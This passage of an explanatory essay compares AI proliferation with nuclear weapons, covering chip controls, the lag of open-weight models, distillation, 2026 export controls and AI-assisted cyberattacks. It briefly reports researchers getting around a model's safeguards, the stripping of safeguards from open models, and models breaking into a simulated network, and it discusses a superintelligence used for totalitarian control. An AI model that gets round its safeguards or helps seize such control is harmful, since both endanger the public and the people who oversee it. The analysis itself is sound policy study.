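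Bostrom lists many of the dangers himself. Such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or let a majority persecute people with unpopular opinions. A world government would be a single point of failure, since no other country could show a better way. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

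One practical difficulty with such a system is that dangerous people are so rare. If one person in a million is dangerous, there are about 8,000 in the world. A test that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each real threat. Bostrom thinks that, after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.01 per cent of innocent people.

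Governments have also abused the powers they took to fight the dynamiters. Steven Johnson, in Next Big Idea Club's *The Epic Struggle Between Anarchists and the Surveillance State*, traces modern surveillance partly to the threat from anarchists. Jensen credits surveillance with some successes, but some police agents were dangerous themselves. Joan Rull, a police informer in Barcelona, planted bombs he was supposed to help the authorities find. In 1911 a double agent murdered the Russian prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, at the opera in Kiev, after the police had given him a ticket.

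Better supervision might prevent scandals like these, but someone would still have to supervise the supervisors. Bostrom accepts that, in theory, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. That would make the world safer from millions of potential attackers but much more dependent on the restraint of one government.

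## Whether advanced AI stays with a few developers

No private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, but private companies developed and own today's most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. AI is therefore not confined to states, but it might still stay with a small number of holders. Writers on both sides of that question draw on the nuclear record.

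Companies train an AI model by using specialised chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. The best models at any time are called the frontier.

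Millions of people can use a closed AI model while only one company holds it, an arrangement that has no equivalent with nuclear weapons. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut people off. These safeguards are imperfect, but they are a reason to leave a closed model's customers out when counting holders, and to include anyone who downloads a model's weights.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

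*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes one of the most detailed cases for the nuclear comparison. It bases the comparison on computing power, or compute, which it calls the main determinant of what a model can do. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute developers use for a model and the model's scores on standard tests. People can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make well, so governments can count them.

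They therefore want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would visit data centres. Tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and the chips might also transmit their location.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rival states to restrain one another through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They consider terrorists less predictable, so they want to limit what terrorists can do rather than rely on their choices. They also credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, because fissile material has been hard to obtain, but Aum Shinrikyo made its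 own nerve agent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison with nuclear technology for three reasons. AI is useful in almost every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a model slightly behind the frontier is still valuable. And AI has no ingredient that a cartel of suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to learn to make better ones. Companies can also use chips in other countries. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models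 in Southeast Asian data centres to get around American restrictions.

Smuggling alone does not make chip controls useless, just as thefts of uranium have not made nuclear controls useless. A frontier model needs a very large number of chips running at once, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. A terrorist group would probably find it much harder than Alibaba to assemble a data centre unnoticed. Klyman and Piliero, who are sceptical of the nuclear comparison overall, accept that limits on chips can restrict who builds the most advanced models.

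The comparison with nuclear weapons fails more seriously once someone has trained a model. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. A.Q. Khan's customers bought plans and second-hand parts, then struggled for years to make them work, while a person who downloads an open-weight model gets a working model. A thief could also copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner might never notice.

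*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some of them acknowledge the limits of the comparison. Sastry and colleagues, for example, favour governing AI through chips, but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. In this case, controls on chips can slow the training of new frontier models and make large ones harder to run, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

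### How far behind the open models are

How quickly AI spreads therefore depends largely on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model as good as the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

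Other measurements give longer lags, especially for cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on separate hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model in mid-2026, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor in October. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by the software organisation Mozilla, which compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete.

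| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

Even these figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

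Closed models' lead over open ones nearly disappeared, then grew again. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's figures for the lead as about 8 percentage points in January 2024, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 points in mid-2026.

Many people who can download a leading open model cannot run it. Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up includes at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used. But smaller machines may soon be able to run models as capable as today's leading ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A rich organisation might therefore be only months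 behind the best models, and a hobbyist about a year behind.

### Distillation and efficiency

Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In one Chinese project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. A Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

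An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. A distilled model lacks some of the original's abilities, and its makers still need computing power. The researchers in the Alibaba project warned that heavy reliance on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A company could protect a model from distillation by keeping it private, but it would then lose the income from selling access.

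Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If this continues, a developer can match today's models with 1/36 of the compute after two years and 1/216 after three. The rate is uncertain, though. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would need about a seventh of today's compute after two years.

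Suppose that a developer has the same methods as the leader but only 1/*k* of its compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and nothing else changes, the developer will match the leader's present model after

ln *k* / ln 6 years

This takes just under three months with two thirds of the leader's compute, about two and a half years with a hundredth, and nearly four years with a thousandth. A lag of three months therefore suggests that the developers of the best open models have a lot of compute themselves or gain a great deal from distillation. It does not suggest that a small private group could train such a model.

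A small group does not need to train its own advanced model as long as a large company publishes one. Much of the present spread of advanced AI therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If they all stopped publishing, small groups might have to wait years instead of months for new abilities, though the models already published would remain available.

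### What keeps the newest models in few hands

Efficiency gains make older models cheap, but the leading companies use the same gains, along with more chips, to build better ones. Kembery reported in 2024 that a model trained with ten times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, might cost billions of dollars. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that investment in training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees AI use spreading widely while production stays concentrated, as also happened with personal computers and the internet.

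Some of the most capable models never reach the public. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release in April 2026 and gave access only to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the American government. The measured lags are between open models and closed ones that anyone can use, so they do not include any lead companies have from models they keep from the public.

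The American government has also begun to control releases. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers would voluntarily let the government examine their models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the maximum period as thirty days. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, and from a restricted version of Mythos. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* records that access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days. (Anthropic said that other available models could already do what the researchers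 had demonstrated.)

Later that month, OpenAI initially released its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that this should not become "the long-term default". The government reportedly finished its framework in August but has not published it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

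China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies while officials finalise the rules. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as ranking among the world's ten best. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences.

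So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government has done much to stop companies from publishing weights. The American framework reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, a column in The Indian Express, argues that China's rules change little today but would let officials slow or stop publication whenever they chose. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won Chinese companies users and trust around the world, which gives China a reason to keep allowing it. But if China did restrict publication, the supply of new open models could shrink quickly, because most of the leading ones are Chinese.

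### Being first and staying alone

The United States built the first atomic bomb but was the only country with one for just four years. To keep its monopoly, it would have had to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and it did not, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Secrecy did not preserve the monopoly either. Hatz discusses a study in which Toby Ord argues from the record of Soviet spying that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would leave rival AI developers close behind the leader.

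The visible lead of closed AI models over open ones is a matter of months. That would be too short to make much difference if AI improved only gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn expect. But Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that the first state to have superintelligent AI could use it to speed up all its other military research. It might then gain a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals at its mercy. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

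If rivals sabotaged any such project in time, no state would get that far. But they would have to know how close the project was to success, and American intelligence badly misjudged how close the Soviet Union was to its first nuclear test. A developer's most advanced model might also be easier to hide than a reactor, even if its data centre is not.

Many people could misuse AI if the models available to them are capable enough, however far ahead the leading developer is. A few companies or governments could still dominate, depending on how large the leader's advantage is and what the leader can do with it before others catch up. Both dangers could therefore grow at once if dangerous models spread widely while one company or government pulled further ahead.

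### Software flaws as a test of non-use

Cyberattacks offer a better test of restraint than nuclear weapons do, because many people already have the means to carry them out. AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to the French technology site Clubic (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

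The low share does not show that people who could do a great deal of damage mostly choose not to. The figures count flaws, not attackers or victims. A criminal who breaks in through one flaw has no need of the others, and can use that same flaw against thousands of computers. A share of 1.4 per cent also means about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025 at the same rate, so the number roughly doubled.

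That increase helps separate the possible explanations. If attackers already had all the flaws they needed, or had only enough skill and time to exploit a fixed number, the extra flaws should have roughly halved the share exploited. That share stayed the same, which fits better with the idea that most flaws are not worth exploiting, perhaps because they are minor or affect little-used software. But limited skill could still matter if AI made attackers more productive as quickly as it uncovered flaws. The count also misses attacks nobody has noticed, and attackers have had little time to use flaws found in the autumn.

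Skill is becoming a weaker barrier. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result still shows that a model can now supply much of the skill an attack requires, but not that these models would defeat a well-defended company.

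Both OpenAI models are closed. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cyber ability, one will match them in 2027, although AISI has warned that past lags may not predict whether open models can repeat the latest jumps. Its release would be close to a test that never happened with nuclear weapons, in which private groups suddenly become more capable. If attacks on hospitals and power grids stayed rare after that, fear of punishment and better defences might be part of the reason, but it might also be that few people want to do such damage.

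The result would still be limited evidence about weapons that kill, because many hackers want money and need their victims alive to pay them. Someone willing to extort a hospital might be horrified by the idea of starting a pandemic, and the few people who want mass death might have no interest in hacking.

### Misuse by many, domination by a few

People who want to restrict open models worry most about the rare user who wants to do great harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to make it easier for such people to create biological weapons or attack essential services. A developer that discovers its closed model can help with this may be able to withdraw it, but AISI points out that published weights can never be withdrawn and that people can remove an open model's safeguards. If enough people have such a model, even a very low rate of misuse could lead to disaster.

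Open models also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same Next Web article, a critic named Papadatos replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good argument for giving defenders the strongest models first. AISI similarly says that the lag gives defenders a few months to prepare.

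But withholding the strongest models gives more power to whoever has them. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could use it for surveillance and build a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. A company with such a lead might be able to do much the same. Makrehchi considers concentrated control over compute, data and platforms the most significant risk. The restrictions of 2026 raised a milder version of the problem, because the American government used unpublished criteria to decide who could use certain models.

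Both worries are reasonable, and a measure against one danger can easily make the other worse. Licences for chips could keep terrorists from training a model and also protect today's leading developers from competition. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, in Boudreaux's view because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports Boudreaux's warning that rivals will not see a similar arrangement for AI as fair.

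Some measures would reduce the risk of abuse without giving more people access to dangerous models. De Mooy accepts that governments should review frontier models before release. She wants them to publish the level of ability that triggers a review and set a time limit for reviews, but keep the details of their tests secret. The Atlantic Council article calls for Congress to set the rules, so that a president cannot change them at will. These measures would make it harder for officials to favour one company or punish another. They would do little to limit a government or company that kept its best model for itself and never applied to release it.
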